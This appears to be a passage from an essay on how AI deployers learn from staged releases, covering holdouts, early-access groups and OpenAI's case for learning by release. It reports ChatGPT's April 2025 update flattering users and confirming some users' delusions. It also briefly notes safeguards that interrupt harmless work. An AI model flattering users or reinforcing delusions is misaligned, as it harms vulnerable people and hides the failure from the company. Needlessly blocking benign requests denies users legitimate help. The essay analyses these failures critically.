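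Another option is to predict the long-term effect from early data. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for two experiments on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users. Its method reduced prediction bias by 59.8% on average compared with two simpler methods. It assumes that a change affects later behaviour only through things the company records, such as how often people log in. Someone who is slowly withdrawing from friends may log in as often as before, so the method would miss the harm.

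Companies can also keep a holdout, a small group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved. Xu and colleagues describe holdouts of about 5% of users that last more than a month. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps a group that receives none of the changes it is testing, to measure their combined effect over time. For an assistant, a holdout means running an old model alongside the new one, which takes extra computing capacity.

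### Release to chosen groups

A deployer can choose its first users instead of drawing them at random. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their software. Their experience could show how well the model found flaws in real programs and where it failed.

The preview could reveal very little about how the public would use such a model. The organisations had access for one purpose, so their requests could not show how often people would ask about a divorce or a rash. They were also a poor sample for estimating misuse, because Anthropic had chosen the participants.

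In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Only general use could show how often they would interrupt harmless work, since that depends on what ordinary people ask. But the logs cannot fully show what people would have done without the safeguards, because some users will reword their requests or stop asking.

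*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Such a board could widen the range of uses that a company sees before general release. Testers would also have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But the board would still have to guess which groups matter, and could not easily include people whose use nobody has thought of.

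### Who bears the cost of learning by release?

Since GPT-3, OpenAI has argued for releasing models in order to learn from their use. In a 2022 company post, Miles Brundage and seven co-authors wrote that deployment had taught OpenAI far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had made a related argument about GPT-2, telling MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work and would have to create them if none existed.

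Critics object that the public bears the risk of these experiments. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, write that OpenAI adjusted a product used by hundreds of millions of people and "inadvertently" destabilised some of their minds. These users have not agreed to be part of a test and may not know that the model has changed.

The problem began before the April update. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them, so restoring the previous version in April probably did not remove the whole problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

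This weakens the case for learning by release as OpenAI practised it. The public had been using ChatGPT for more than two years, but the company could not learn how common such distress was without measuring it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by Longreads, that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user". He thinks companies also have a financial reason not to notice such distress.

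Release is best at revealing failures that users notice and the company can reverse. One example is the obvious flattery in OpenAI's April update, which the company began withdrawing three days after finishing the rollout. Release is much less good at revealing failures that prevent people from recognising them. Someone whose delusions ChatGPT confirms may rate the conversation highly and never complain.

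A company can also learn from real use without exposing everyone to an update. If OpenAI had given the April update to 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have used it instead of 500 million. OpenAI would probably have received fewer complaints, because people in a small test rarely know that their version is different. It would therefore have needed graders for sycophancy and distress to learn as much.

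The opt-in phase that OpenAI proposed would partly answer the objection about consent, but volunteers are likely to resemble early adopters more than the people at greatest risk. A deployer could use volunteers to discover new kinds of failure, then use a small random group to measure how common those failures are. It could set limits in advance for stopping the test.
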